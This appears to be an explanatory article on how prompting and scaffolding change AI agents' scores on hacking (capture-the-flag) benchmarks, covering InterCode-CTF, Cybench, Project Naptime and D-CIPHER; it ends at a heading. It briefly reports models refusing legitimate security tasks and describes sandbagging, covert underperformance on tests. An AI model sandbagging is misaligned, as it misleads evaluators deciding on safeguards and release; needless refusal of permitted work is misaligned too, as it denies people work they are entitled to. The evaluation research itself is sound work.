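# Eliciting hacking ability from AI agents: how prompting and scaffolding change what tests measure

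## What a hacking score measures

Elicitation means getting an AI model to show the most it can do on a task. It matters in computer security because AI developers and governments use hacking tests to judge how much a language model could help an attacker. The people running a test write the instructions, pick the tools, set the number of tries and decide how much text the model may read and write. Changing any of these can change the score, even if the model stays the same.

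A model's score can change a lot with the setup and the number of tries. In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) ran OpenAI's model GPT-4o on 85 hacking exercises of high-school level. GPT-4o solved 26 with a bare setup and one try per exercise, and 79 with a better setup and up to five tries. The model may have had the skill all along, the setup may have supplied part of it, or some of the 79 solutions may not demonstrate the skill they appear to.

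### From a language model to an agent

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It can explain how to inspect a suspicious file but cannot open one. In early hacking systems, a person had to type in the commands the model suggested and paste back the results. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers then gave models tools, feedback from the computer and a memory that lasts from one step to the next. The result is an agent, a language model run in a loop, choosing actions such as shell commands (typed instructions to an operating system) and reading their results.

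Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024), in *Cybench*, write the loop as three operations:

$$r_t, a_t = \text{Act}(m_t)$$
$$s_t, o_t = \text{Execute}(s_{t-1}, a_t)$$
$$m_{t+1} = \text{Update}(m_t, r_t, o_t)$$

At step $t$, the model reads its memory $m_t$ and writes a response $r_t$, which contains an action $a_t$. Ordinary software then carries out the action on the test computer, changing the computer's state from $s_{t-1}$ to $s_t$, and collects the output $o_t$. The software adds the response and the output to the memory, and the next step begins.

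Only the first line describes the model itself, since the other two are design decisions. Zhang and colleagues kept the opening instructions and the last three rounds in memory, so whatever the agent learned in round two was gone by round six unless the model had copied it into its own notes. They also stopped each unaided attempt after 15 rounds. Everything around the model that makes it an agent is called the scaffold, or harness. It consists of the prompts, tools, memory, control loop and any division of work.

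### Capture-the-flag tasks and the solve rate

Most hacking tests for agents borrow their tasks from capture-the-flag (CTF) competitions. *NYU CTF Bench* (Shao, Jancheska and colleagues, 2024) traces these competitions back to the DEF CON hacker conference in 1993. Usually, a competitor receives some files or the address of a deliberately vulnerable server, and must recover a hidden string of characters called the flag. The task categories are cryptography, web security, reverse engineering (working out what a program does from its compiled form), forensics, exploitation of flaws in programs, and miscellaneous.

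*Language Agents as Hackers*, by Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues, gives a harmless example in which the agent must find the flag, a string of text, in a given file without running the file. OpenAI's GPT-4 listed the folder, checked that a standard utility for extracting readable text from files was installed, and used it to search for the word that begins the competition's flags. The agent submits the flag it finds, and a program compares it with the stored answer. Much of the appeal of this kind of test is that no human has to judge the work.

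Three collections of such tasks, or benchmarks, recur in the research.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Drawn from | Level | Guide to difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode-CTF | 100 | picoCTF | High school | Benchmark's creators needed 3.5 minutes per task on average |
| NYU CTF Bench | 200 | CSAW, a New York University competition, 2017–2023 | University | Organisers' points, from 1 to 500 |
| Cybench | 40 | Four competitions, 2022–2024 | Professional | Fastest human team needed from 2 minutes to 24 hours 54 minutes |

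The early scores on these benchmarks are now out of date. GPT-4 solved 40 of the 100 InterCode-CTF tasks in 2023, and the best model in the first Cybench experiments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 17.5 percent. In 2025, according to the British AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models started to complete expert-level cyber tasks, which typically require ten or more years of experience. The old experiments are still useful for studying measurement because their designers published the setups in detail.

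The main score reported is usually the solve rate, the share of a benchmark's tasks that an agent solves. Each task counts equally, whatever its difficulty, and is scored as either solved or unsolved. Solving one more task therefore adds 2.5 percentage points on Cybench and half a point on NYU CTF Bench. An agent that misses only the last step of a task scores the same as one that never got started. On Cybench, OpenAI's o1-preview solved 10 percent of the tasks. When Zhang and colleagues broke the tasks into intermediate questions and gave credit for each, the same model scored 46.8 percent. More recent work, such as *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026), builds partial credit into the benchmark from the start.

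Benchmarks also differ in what they count as "solved". On Cybench, the first answer ends the attempt, but the agent also gets credit if the flag appears in the output of one of its commands. On InterCode-CTF, a wrong answer only uses up a turn, but the agent must submit the right one before its turns run out. Turtayev and colleagues watched agents find flags and then run out of turns before submitting them. The number of tasks counted also varies, because later teams dropped tasks they considered unusable. Three published results on InterCode-CTF are 24 of 81, 40 of 100 and 81 of 85. These results also come from different models, so the differences between 29, 40 and 95 percent reflect several changes at once.

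### Elicited ability and latent ability

Elicited ability is what evaluators have observed a model do under one stated setup. Latent ability is what the model could do under some suitable setup, whether or not anyone has found it. The difference between them is the elicitation gap. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists techniques for closing it, including prompts that encourage the model to break a task into parts, access to a command line or the internet, choosing the best of several answers, and having several copies of a model criticise one another. The institute cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would.

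"Some suitable setup" needs a limit, or the idea collapses. Let $E(s)$ be the solve rate that a model would average over many runs under setup $s$, and let $S$ be the class of setups that the evaluator allows. Latent ability relative to that class is then

$$L(S) = \max_{s \in S} E(s)$$

and the elicitation gap for a particular setup is $L(S) - E(s)$. Enlarging $S$ can only raise $L(S)$ or leave it alone. If the class includes a setup in which the prompt contains a written solution to every task, then any model that can copy text has a latent ability close to 100 percent, and the number has stopped telling anyone about hacking.

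A model with no tools, the same model with a shell and the same model with a solution in front of it are taking three different tests. *InterCode* (Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the gap between the first two, using database queries instead of hacking. GPT-4 answered 9.1 percent of the questions correctly when it had to write the query in one go, and 73.7 percent when it could run queries, read the results and revise within ten turns. Not all of that rise came from seeing results, because the loop stopped as soon as the scoring program awarded full marks, which gave GPT-4 up to ten graded guesses.

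Guidance from a person also changes the test. On Cybench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with an interactive terminal solved 20 percent of the tasks unaided, taking the best of three attempts. When the evaluators first led it through intermediate questions, such as which file holds the weakness, it captured 27.5 percent of the flags, and the hardest task it solved went from one that took the fastest human team 11 minutes to one that took just over two hours. The unaided score is closer to what an attacker could do with the model alone, while the guided score is closer to what an attacker who already knows which questions to ask could do. The gain was only three tasks, and in a separate comparison with single attempts, guidance lowered the scores of three models out of eight, so the size of the effect is uncertain. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a paper on models that handle images as well as text,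 makes the same distinction in its metrics, which separate a model's success on a step when it must manage the earlier steps itself from its success when the evaluator supplies them correctly.

Where to draw the boundary of $S$ depends partly on which attackers one is worried about. The AI Security Institute ties the choice to the attacker, since a lone amateur and a well-funded group differ in prompting skill, security knowledge and the computing power they can buy. Definitions also differ on whether to allow further training. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts an ability as latent if prompting or steering (adjusting the model's internal activity as it runs) can bring it out, and as absent if the model needs further training to acquire it. METR (2024), a research organisation that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, includes modest additional training in its elicitation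 guidelines, on the grounds that a thief, a laboratory employee or anyone who downloads an openly released model could do the same. A skill that takes a few hours of training to surface would therefore fall within METR's boundary but count as absent under the paper's definition. METR's boundary is the sensible one for deciding whether to release a model's weights.

### Why an agent fails a task

An agent that fails to capture a flag scores zero whether the model lacks the ability, the setup didn't draw it out, or the model withheld it.

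Yang and colleagues read most of GPT-4's 60 failures on InterCode-CTF as lack of ability, because GPT-4 tended to repeat its commands with small changes when an approach did not work, and it solved nothing that took five turns or more. But the setup also affected the results. The team could not score GPT-3.5 and two open models because those models did not reliably write commands in a form that the software could read. Turtayev and colleagues later threw out 15 of the 100 tasks, twelve of them because they depended on internet resources that were not available, so some of GPT-4's failures may have had little to do with its ability. The effect of setup was clearer on Cybench, where Zhang and colleagues capped each response at 2,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and o1-preview often returned nothing until they raised its cap to 32,768. If they had kept the lower cap, the results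 would have made o1-preview look weak.

A model can also openly withhold ability by refusing a task. Two Claude models declined some Cybench tasks on ethical grounds, even though the prompt described the work as a legitimate security exercise. A model may instead sandbag, which means covertly performing below its ability on a test. The record of the attempt may then look like ordinary incompetence.

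METR recommends reading the record of every failed run and sorting the failures. It calls a failure spurious if a small fix would remove it across nearly all tasks. Examples are a bug that cuts off the instructions, a refusal, and an answer submitted unchecked with plenty of budget left. Evaluators should repair these and rerun the task, or count the run as a success. Failures with no obvious fix, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical point, are "real". Others fall in between because a change that helps on one task does harm on others. The scheme is practical, but METR concedes that it is based on experience and that no experiment has confirmed the categories. The "real" category is also defined only by the lack of an obvious fix. METR allows that such a failure may come from an inadequate scaffold, so the label can reflect the evaluators' failure to find a fix as well as the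 model's lack of ability.

A single failure is especially unreliable evidence, because an unlucky run, an ambiguous question or a program that misreads the answer can each cause one. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) therefore treats an isolated failed item as an observation and bases diagnoses only on patterns across many similar items.

### Why a score rises

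If evaluators improve the setup and the solve rate rises, the new setup may have revealed ability the model already had, or it may have done part of the task for the model. The rise may also be measurement error.

Giving an agent enough turns to submit a flag it has already found clearly reveals ability, while telling it which file contains the weakness clearly helps it. Many changes fall between these two cases. Turtayev and colleagues installed a specialised program for cryptography tasks, and in their best configuration, which reached 81 of 85, a stronger model wrote the plan that GPT-4o then followed. Choosing the right program is a skill, and real attackers have such programs, but the program contains knowledge that the model then doesn't need. One usable test comes from METR's treatment of missing facts. If advice is general enough to go into the prompt for every task, a failure caused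 by its absence is spurious, and the evaluator may add the advice. If it helps with only one task, the model's not knowing it is a real failure, and an evaluator who adds it is solving part of the task.

Measurement errors can come from luck, faulty scoring or contamination, which means that the model's training data included test tasks or their answers. Turtayev and colleagues began to suspect their results when an agent built on an older model got stuck on one task and started offering flags from other tasks. They then told an agent to submit flags without solving anything, and it got nine right. It got seven of those within two turns, which the team took as a sign that the tasks were easy, but they still concluded that the training data probably contained part of the benchmark. Nine guessable flags cannot by themselves explain GPT-4o's rise from 26 solved tasks to 79. Remembered write-ups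 of the solutions could explain somewhat more of it, but the solve rate alone cannot show whether they do. More broadly, according to He and colleagues, all-or-nothing scores cannot separate real ability from a good fit to the benchmark, and CTF-style tests tend to overstate what agents can do against real systems.

### Why success and failure are unequal evidence

If an agent captured a flag, and the evaluators have ruled out a leaked answer, a lucky guess and task-specific help, then the model can do that task under at least one allowed setup. A failure shows much less, because it concerns only the setups that someone tried. In the formula above, latent ability is a maximum over setups, so the result from any one setup is a lower bound on it, apart from the luck of the run. Low scores don't set an upper bound, however many setups are tested, because an untried setup might do better.

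Repeated failures can still be good evidence that a model lacks an ability. The evidence is stronger when skilled people have tried hard with varied setups, when further effort has stopped producing gains, and when the same procedure gets the expected score from a model whose ability is already known. Judging this requires knowing how well the testers searched for a setup that works, which a solve rate alone doesn't show.

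This becomes a problem when a test helps decide whether a model is safe to release. An example protocol from METR (2024) links higher scores to stronger protective measures, so a developer who wants to release with light safeguards needs a low score, and poor elicitation can produce one even if the model is capable. If the evaluators overestimate the model, the developer spends money on unnecessary safeguards or holds back a useful product. If they underestimate it, the ability they missed may be discovered only after release, when many people are trying prompts and tools the evaluators never thought of. A developer who has published the weights cannot take them back. METR therefore asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and suggests testing this declaration by having another team try to beat the score.

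## Improving the agent around an unchanged model

The best-documented search for a better setup used InterCode-CTF, the benchmark of 100 high-school tasks. Between 2023 and the end of 2024, the best published solve rate rose from 40 to 95 percent. Changes to the agent account for much of that rise, but later teams also used other models, allowed more attempts and dropped some tasks.

### The InterCode-CTF scores

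Yang and colleagues published the first result in 2023, when GPT-4 solved 40 of 100 tasks. They gave the model a short prompt explaining the shell, the loop and the aim, and stopped it after ten turns. They concluded that language agents had some security knowledge but could not yet carry out multi-step tasks. In March 2024, Google DeepMind reported that its Gemini 1.0 model solved 24 of 81. That September, an agent called EnIGMA solved 72 of 100. Its designers had given it interactive tools, which are programs that stay open and wait for further input, such as a text editor. In December, Turtayev and colleagues at Palisade Research solved 81 of 85 with agents that had no interactive tools.

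These scores are now out of date. *Capture the Flags* (2026), a study that rewrites the code of CTF tasks to see whether agents can still solve them, found that several InterCode tasks no longer distinguish between models. The Palisade experiments are still useful because the team recorded what it changed and measured many of the changes separately.

### What Palisade changed

Palisade started from the 2023 agent, which had ten turns per task. At each turn, the model saw only its last five commands, with every output cut to 500 characters.

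The team began by fixing problems with the existing setup. It showed the model the full history of the attempt and raised the cap on each output to 3,500 characters. It added two turns so that agents had time to submit the flags they found. It installed programs that the models had tried to use and moved the environment to Kali Linux, a version made for security testing. It also switched on structured output, an OpenAI feature that forces the model's reply into a preset format. Previously, the software had to extract the command from whatever the model wrote. With the feature on, GPT-4o was better at submitting flags in the right form and writing commands that ran.

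The next changes concerned how the model reasons. In a design called Plan&Solve, the agent lists the files, writes a plan and then follows it. Having it plan again before turn six improved the results. In ReAct, short for reasoning and acting, the model writes a thought before every action, based on the task and what it has seen so far, and then uses that thought as part of the input for its next command. A ReAct agent with GPT-4o and ten turns completed 83 percent of the tasks.

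The final design, ReAct&Plan, allowed 30 turns and inserted a single plan before turn 12. OpenAI's o1-preview, a stronger reasoning model, wrote the plan, and GPT-4o did everything else. With up to five attempts at each, this agent solved 81 tasks.

Palisade also tried a more elaborate method, Tree of Thoughts. At each turn the agent proposed five actions, tried each from the same starting point, and continued from the two most promising. Tree of Thoughts did no better than ReAct&Plan, and the team found that running plain ReAct several times worked better.

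A prompting method can raise the success rate on one kind of task and lower it on another. In the earlier InterCode experiments, Yang and colleagues compared ReAct with a plain loop, both using GPT-3.5. ReAct raised the success rate from 47.3 to 58.7 percent on database queries but lowered it from 46.5 to 20.5 percent on shell tasks. Part of that drop may have occurred because the plain loop stopped automatically at a correct answer, while the ReAct agent had to judge for itself when it had finished. Even so, an evaluator cannot assume that ReAct will help on new tasks just because it helped on InterCode-CTF.

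### Removing one part at a time

In an ablation, researchers remove or change one part of a system to see how much the result depends on it. Turtayev and colleagues changed one thing at a time in their best agent and ran it again with five attempts per task.

| Change to the best agent | Solved, of 85 | Tasks lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | – |
| GPT-4o writes the plan instead of o1-preview | 79 | 2 |
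| No plan, only ReAct | 78 | 3 |
| No extra packages installed | 78 | 3 |
| Commands cut off after 10 seconds instead of 5 minutes | 78 | 3 |
| 10 turns instead of 30 | 77 | 4 |
| No structured output | 73 | 8 |
| Smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, for thoughts and actions | 71 | 10 |

Removing structured output reduced the agent's score more than any other change to the scaffold. The agent solved eight fewer tasks, almost as large a drop as from replacing GPT-4o with a smaller model. A rule about the format of replies contains no knowledge of hacking, so GPT-4o very probably could already solve those eight tasks, and the old software had been preventing it from doing so. The extra packages are closer to outside help, but they made a difference of only three tasks.

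Turtayev and colleagues call ReAct their most significant improvement. Every row of the table includes ReAct, so the table cannot show whether this is true. Their evidence is that agents built around ReAct beat those built around the other designs.

Differences of two, three or four tasks could also be luck. The team gives one count for each configuration and doesn't measure how much it would vary if they ran the same agent again. Suppose that on ten of the 85 tasks, the agent has a 30 percent chance of succeeding in each attempt. It will fail all five attempts at such a task with probability $0.7^5 \approx 0.17$, so it will miss about 1.7 of the ten on average, and two runs of an identical agent will often differ by a task or two. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) tests whether swapping a coding agent's harness changes its score more than running the same harness again. Averaged over seven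 models, three harnesses did equally well on a set of hard coding tasks. Scores did differ for particular pairings of model and harness, but which harness did best depended on the model.

This kind of ablation can also understate the parts' combined effect. With five attempts per task, a retry may make up for a missing tool, and a good thought may make up for a missing plan. The losses in the six scaffold rows add up to 23 tasks, even though two of those rows concern the plan. The basic agent with GPT-4o solved 43 tasks in ten attempts, 38 fewer than the best agent. The rest of the gap must come from changes that were not tested separately, such as ReAct and the fuller history, or from parts that can compensate for one another.

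### The same model in the basic and the improved agent

The headline result of 81 solved tasks used plans written by o1-preview, so it mixes the abilities of two models. The result in which GPT-4o wrote its own plans makes a fairer comparison. GPT-4o solved 43 of the 85 tasks in up to ten attempts with the basic agent, and 79 in up to five attempts with the improved one.

The basic agent had ten attempts at each task, twice as many as the improved agent. With only five, it would probably have solved fewer than 43 tasks, so at an equal number of attempts the improvements added at least 36 solved tasks, luck aside. But the improved agent could use more turns on each task, up to 150 (five attempts of 30) compared with 100 for the basic agent.

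The extra turns seem to explain little of the improvement. In the ablation's ten-turn row, the improved agent had five attempts of ten turns each, half the basic agent's allowance, and still solved 77 tasks. The row lists o1-preview as the planner, but the plan came just before turn 12. Unless the team moved it forward, the agent never received a plan, and GPT-4o solved the 77 tasks alone. Either way, most of the rise from 43 to 79 comes from better use of the model's turns. The agent may have solved some tasks from memory, which Palisade's own checks could not rule out.

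With the basic agent, the older GPT-4 solved more tasks than GPT-4o, 40 to 26 in one attempt and 53 to 43 in ten. An evaluator who tested only that agent would have reported that the newer model was the weaker hacker. Turtayev and colleagues give no result for GPT-4 with the improved agent, so we don't know which model is actually better. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes a rise from 40 to 92 percent but mistakenly attributes the 40 percent to GPT-4o instead of GPT-4.

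### How dropped tasks change the percentage

GPT-4 solved 40 tasks in 2023, and it solved 40 again when Palisade ran the basic agent with a single attempt. The score rose from 40 to 47 percent because Palisade had removed 15 of the 100 tasks. For the same reason, 81 solved tasks give a score of 95 percent. That score would be 81 percent if the excluded tasks counted as failed.

Palisade had good reasons for the exclusions. Twelve tasks needed internet resources that were unavailable, two required the agent to look at images, and one had a stored flag that no longer matched the website it came from. Yang and colleagues had solved every task by hand inside the test environment in 2023, so at least some of these tasks had broken since. Counting a broken task as a failure understates the model's ability.

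Palisade's 95 percent can't be compared directly with EnIGMA's 72 percent, because Palisade's score covers 85 tasks and EnIGMA's covers all 100. If EnIGMA solved none of the 15 excluded tasks, it solved 72 of the remaining 85, or 85 percent. If it solved all 15, it solved 57 of the 85, or 67 percent. Palisade's lead on the common tasks is therefore between 11 and 28 percentage points. If the excluded tasks were already broken when EnIGMA ran, the lead is 11 points.

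Percentage scores are least informative in categories with few tasks. GPT-4 had solved none of the four binary exploitation tasks, which ask the agent to exploit a flaw in a compiled program. Palisade reports 100 percent in that category and calls it saturated, but only one task was left in it.

Other teams have used different totals. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) excluded ten tasks, which leaves 90. DeepMind used 81, but the exclusions Palisade attributes to DeepMind would leave 78. A percentage on InterCode-CTF means little without a list of the tasks it covers. Turtayev and colleagues published their results task by task, so other teams can recalculate the scores on the tasks they have in common.

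### Project Naptime

Half a year before Palisade's paper, two members of Project Zero, Google's security team, found a similar gap on another benchmark. CyberSecEval 2, from Meta, tests whether a model can find and trigger memory errors in small programs. Meta gave the model the whole source file and asked it to answer with a single input, without letting it reason first or run anything. The models did badly, and Meta concluded that in their current state they were unlikely to disrupt attack or defence.

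Glazunov and Brand (2024) thought the test was unrealistically hard. Their framework, Project Naptime, lets the model reason at length, browse the code, run Python scripts and use a debugger to inspect the target program as it runs. A controller automatically checks whether the model has succeeded. The model makes many independent attempts of up to 16 steps each, so that it can pursue different ideas.

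They reported that the top score rose from 5 to 100 percent on the buffer overflow tests, and from 24 to 76 percent on the advanced memory corruption tests. A buffer overflow happens when a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data. The scores are averages on a scale from 0 to 1 and include partial credit. Their full results for GPT-4 Turbo make it possible to break these gains into their components.

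| Setup for GPT-4 Turbo | Buffer overflow | Memory corruption | Memory corruption, shortcut removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Same, with better crash detection, 1 attempt | – | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Same, 20 attempts | 0.20 (original detection) | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Naptime, 1 attempt | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Naptime, 20 attempts | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.55 |

The scaffold accounted for nearly all the improvement on buffer overflows. One attempt with Naptime scored 0.71, while 20 attempts with Meta's prompt scored 0.20. With Meta's prompt, the model only ever solved tasks partially.

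The memory corruption result is more mixed. GPT-4 Turbo started from 0.16, so the 24 percent in the headline appears to be from another model. Better crash detection doubled GPT-4 Turbo's score to 0.32 without any change to the agent, because some of the model's inputs had been causing errors that the old test missed. With a single attempt, Naptime raised the score only to 0.36. Most of the remaining gain came from repeated attempts, which lifted the score from 0.36 to 0.76 inside Naptime but only from 0.32 to 0.42 with Meta's prompt.

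Some of those successes also depended on a mistake in the tests. Many of the programs contained a check that crashed on any unexpected character, so the model could easily cause a crash without finding the intended flaw. When Glazunov and Brand removed the check, Naptime's score fell from 0.76 to 0.55. The reliable comparison is between 0.32 and 0.55, which were scored with the same model, number of attempts and crash detection, and without the shortcut. This is still a substantial gain, though much less than a tripling.

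Adding one sentence to the prompt could matter as much as the tools. Meta's prompt for the buffer overflow tests did not include an instruction to exploit a flaw, and Naptime at first omitted it too. When Glazunov and Brand added the instruction, the score of Google's small model Gemini 1.5 Flash rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72 with 20 attempts. The instruction applies equally to every task in the set and contains nothing an attacker would not know, so the earlier failures were spurious by METR's test.

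The full set of tools barely helped GPT-3.5 Turbo on buffer overflows, where it scored 0.19 with Meta's prompt and 0.21 with Naptime, at 20 attempts each. Glazunov and Brand explain that a model must chain several tool calls together correctly to benefit from such an environment, and that smaller models often make a mistake in the sequence. Evaluators who test a weak model only in an elaborate scaffold may be measuring how well it handles the scaffold.

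### Simpler scaffolds for stronger models

Researchers have gradually replaced complex early scaffolds with simpler ones as models have improved, according to *Cochise* (2026), which describes a scaffold for research on automated penetration testing (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses). If a model can plan and keep track of its work unaided, a scaffold that does this for it adds little. Smaller models still gain from the extra structure on tasks that involve several machines.

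A Palisade experiment shows that a strong model can need little custom work. In *GPT-5 at CTFs*, Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025) entered OpenAI's GPT-5 in three live competitions. They either pasted each task into ChatGPT with a prompt of a few sentences or used Codex, OpenAI's ready-made coding agent. In the hardest of the three, GPT-5 finished 25th among the 368 teams that solved at least one task. The tasks were new, so the model could not have memorised them. However, GPT-5 did have help from the software OpenAI built around it in ChatGPT and Codex, and from a person who sometimes showed ChatGPT the error message when its solution failed.

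Even with 2026 models, an evaluation that lets the agent decide when to stop can miss much of what the model can do. Kang, Gwon and Park (2026), in *Stopping Is Not the Limit*, gave agents up to 2,000 turns to develop exploits for known flaws, and counted how many of 16 intermediate and final goals they reached on each task. Most agents stopped long before their turns ran out. On 21 of the tasks, Xiaomi's model MiMo-V2.6-Pro reached 32.4 percent of the goals when the run ended where the agent chose to stop, and 67.0 percent when the scaffold made it continue and managed its notes. The gains faded as the runs grew longer.

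### Opening the search to outside teams

An evaluation team can overlook a good setup because its members share the same assumptions. Petrov and Volkov therefore tried crowdsourcing by inviting outside developers to enter their own agents in two hacking competitions in March 2025.

The first contest, held with the training company Hack The Box, had 20 cryptography and reverse engineering tasks that agents could solve without connecting to another machine. The organisers had used Palisade's ReAct&Plan agent to set the difficulty, aiming for AI to solve about half the tasks. ReAct&Plan solved 14. Four of the seven agents solved 19, including an off-the-shelf copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which Palisade had only prompted for CTF tasks. One independent developer had spent 17 hours on his agent, a modified EnIGMA combined with Claude Code, while the team behind another agent,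 CAI, had spent about 500 hours on theirs. Both agents solved 19 tasks, but with only one task left to solve, the contest could not have shown whether the extra hours helped.

The second competition was harder and covered more kinds of task.

| Agent | First contest, of 20 | Second contest, of 62 |
|---|---|---|
| CAI | 19 | 20 |
| Palisade's Claude Code | 19 | 5 |
| Palisade's ReAct&Plan | 14 | 2 |

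About two-thirds of the tasks in the second contest required the agent to work with a remote machine, and Palisade had not designed its scaffold for that. Anyone who knew only the score of 5 out of 62 would have badly underrated an agent that had solved nearly every task in a contest a week earlier. But this limitation cannot fully explain the low score. About 20 tasks needed no remote machine, and the Claude Code agent solved only five tasks in all, so those 20 were probably also harder for it than the tasks in the first contest.

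CAI could also have scored higher than 20 out of 62. Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025) report in *Cybersecurity AI* that they switched it off after three hours of a contest that ran for days. They work for the company that develops CAI, and their paper is promotional in tone, but the early stop would explain why the agent fell from 22nd place at that point to 859th at the end. They report the same result as 30 flags out of 77, while Petrov and Volkov report it as 20 challenges out of 62.

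Each team in the contests also chose its own model, so the results do not isolate the effect of the scaffold. They show what a varied group of people could get out of the AI available at the time, which is often more useful to know when assessing risk, since attackers choose their models too.

Combining different setups can solve more tasks than using one alone, even when the model stays the same. On Yang and colleagues' 200 shell tasks, GPT-3.5 solved 41 with ReAct and 56 with Plan & Solve, but only 21 tasks were solved by both methods. Together the two methods solved 76 tasks, or 38 percent, compared with 28 percent for Plan & Solve alone. Some of that gain would have come from running one method twice.

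*Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (2026) tested one model in four scaffolds on 33 Cybench tasks. The best scaffolds solved 15 tasks in one attempt, and all four together solved 17. Three attempts per task with the same model had solved 16, so using several scaffolds gained about one task more than repeated attempts. Independent teams seem to add most when the first setup lacks a needed feature, as Palisade's lacked support for remote machines, and much less when the existing scaffolds already work well.

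Outside teams can be hard to recruit. Petrov and Volkov invited nine start-ups that build AI for offensive security, and none took part, though one other start-up and three individuals volunteered without being invited. Governments have tried paying for such help. In 2024, the AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a bounty for new evaluations and agent scaffolds, and offered £2,000 for computing costs to applicants who reached the stage of building an evaluation.

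### When the search may stop

Since an untried setup might always do better, evaluators need a practical reason to stop. A score that has stopped rising is a good reason only if the benchmark still has unsolved tasks and the evaluators have tried different kinds of changes. Palisade's score levelled off at 81 of 85 because the benchmark had almost no unsolved tasks left. On the corrected memory corruption tests, GPT-4 Turbo with Meta's prompt scored 0.32 after ten attempts and still 0.32 after 20, but the same model reached 0.55 with the Naptime scaffold.

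Researchers can also judge a search for improvements by the effort put into it. Petrov and Volkov report that Palisade's gains on InterCode-CTF took five weeks and that the independent developer's agent took 17 hours. Attackers can spend that much time too, so a shorter search is weak evidence of what they could achieve. Under the AI Security Institute's protocol, researchers also begin with a baseline and a pilot study, fix egregious failures, try the prompting techniques that might help, and record the attempts that failed. An outsider can use that record to see how widely the team searched.

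Searching for longer brings a danger of its own, because evaluators who try many setups and report the best will partly be selecting for luck. Let $\hat{E}(s)$ be the solve rate measured in one run of setup $s$, and $E(s)$ the rate it would average over many runs, as before. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{s} \hat{E}(s)\right] \geq \max_{s} E(s)$$

so the best measured score tends to exceed the true rate of even the best setup. Suppose an evaluator tries ten equally good setups on 40 tasks, and each has an even chance of solving any task. Each score then varies around 50 percent with a standard deviation of about 8 points, and the highest of the ten will be about 62 percent on average. This is close to the worst case, since real benchmarks contain many tasks that an agent always solves or never solves. The remedy is to choose the setup on one set of tasks and measure it on another.

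Palisade developed its agents on the same 85 tasks it reported results for, and chose which packages to install by looking at what the models had tried to use on those tasks. The competitions later tested ReAct&Plan on new tasks. It solved 14 of 20 in the first, more than the organisers had expected, so the improvements did not help only on InterCode-CTF. It solved 2 of 62 in the second, where most tasks needed a connection that nobody had needed to build for InterCode-CTF.

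## Dividing the work among several agents: D-CIPHER

In most of the scaffolds described so far, one agent reads the files, tries ideas, writes scripts and submits the flag, all in one growing history. *D-CIPHER* (Udeshi, Shao and colleagues, 2025) splits the work among several language model agents, as human teams do in CTF competitions. Its main comparison is with EnIGMA, the agent with interactive tools. Several of the researchers had also worked on EnIGMA and NYU CTF Bench.

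The D-CIPHER team got its best results with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, so the solve rates are out of date. But the team also ran the system without its main parts to see what each contributed.

### How the agents divide a task

The agents in D-CIPHER are an Auto-prompter, a Planner and a series of Executors. They all work in the same container, an isolated Linux environment that holds the task's files. In the main experiments one model plays all three roles, so the agents differ only in their instructions, tools and what they have in memory.

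For example, one forensics task from NYU CTF Bench consists of a text file of seemingly random numbers and a description stating that the numbers are a QR code.

The Auto-prompter goes first. It has up to five rounds to look at the files, and at the server or program if the task has one, and then writes a prompt for solving the task. In the example, it described the file and suggested turning the numbers into an image and decoding that. If it uses up its rounds without writing a prompt, the software asks for one a last time and, if that fails, uses a template the researchers wrote for that category of task.

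The Planner receives this prompt as its opening message. It explores for a few rounds, makes a plan and delegates the first job to an Executor. The Planner can run shell commands, but it has no tools for creating files or for turning compiled programs back into readable code. The researchers withheld these so that it would delegate instead of trying to solve the task itself. Only the Planner can submit a flag or give up. A wrong flag is rejected, and the attempt continues.

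Each Executor starts with the task details, some tips for the category and the Planner's description of the job. It sees nothing from earlier Executors unless the Planner includes it in that description. It has up to 100 rounds to do the job and write a summary. The software then shuts the Executor down and passes only the summary to the Planner, which revises its plan and delegates the next job to a new Executor. In the QR code example, the Planner first had an Executor examine the file, read the summary, and then delegated the conversion and the decoding.

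The attempt ends when the Planner submits the right flag, gives up or reaches 30 rounds, or when the agents together have spent $3 on calls to the model. Thirty Planner rounds, each with an Executor limited to 100 rounds, would allow about 3,000 Executor rounds, so the attempt usually reaches the $3 limit first.

### Why separate histories should help

An agent's history fills up with failed commands and long listings it no longer needs. Udeshi and colleagues argue that a single agent therefore loses track of the overall problem and starts to invent details. The original single-agent baseline for NYU CTF Bench could also exceed its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once.

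D-CIPHER cuts each command's output at 25,000 characters. An Executor that runs 20 commands with outputs that long still receives half a million characters, while the Planner gets only the summary. The Planner can therefore keep its complete history of plans, delegated jobs and results. The Executors keep all their reasoning but only the last five commands and outputs.

Shorter histories are also cheaper, because the software sends the model its history again at every round. If each round adds $c$ tokens, then $n$ rounds in a single history require the model to read

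$$c(1 + 2 + \dots + n) = \frac{c\,n(n+1)}{2}$$

tokens. Sixty rounds in one history come to $1{,}830c$, while six histories of ten rounds come to $330c$, plus whatever the Planner reads. A single agent could make a similar saving by dropping old outputs, but it would then have no complete record of the attempt. On NYU CTF Bench, D-CIPHER with Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost an average of $2.06 per task, counting failures, compared with $2.62 for EnIGMA.

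### The lead over single agents

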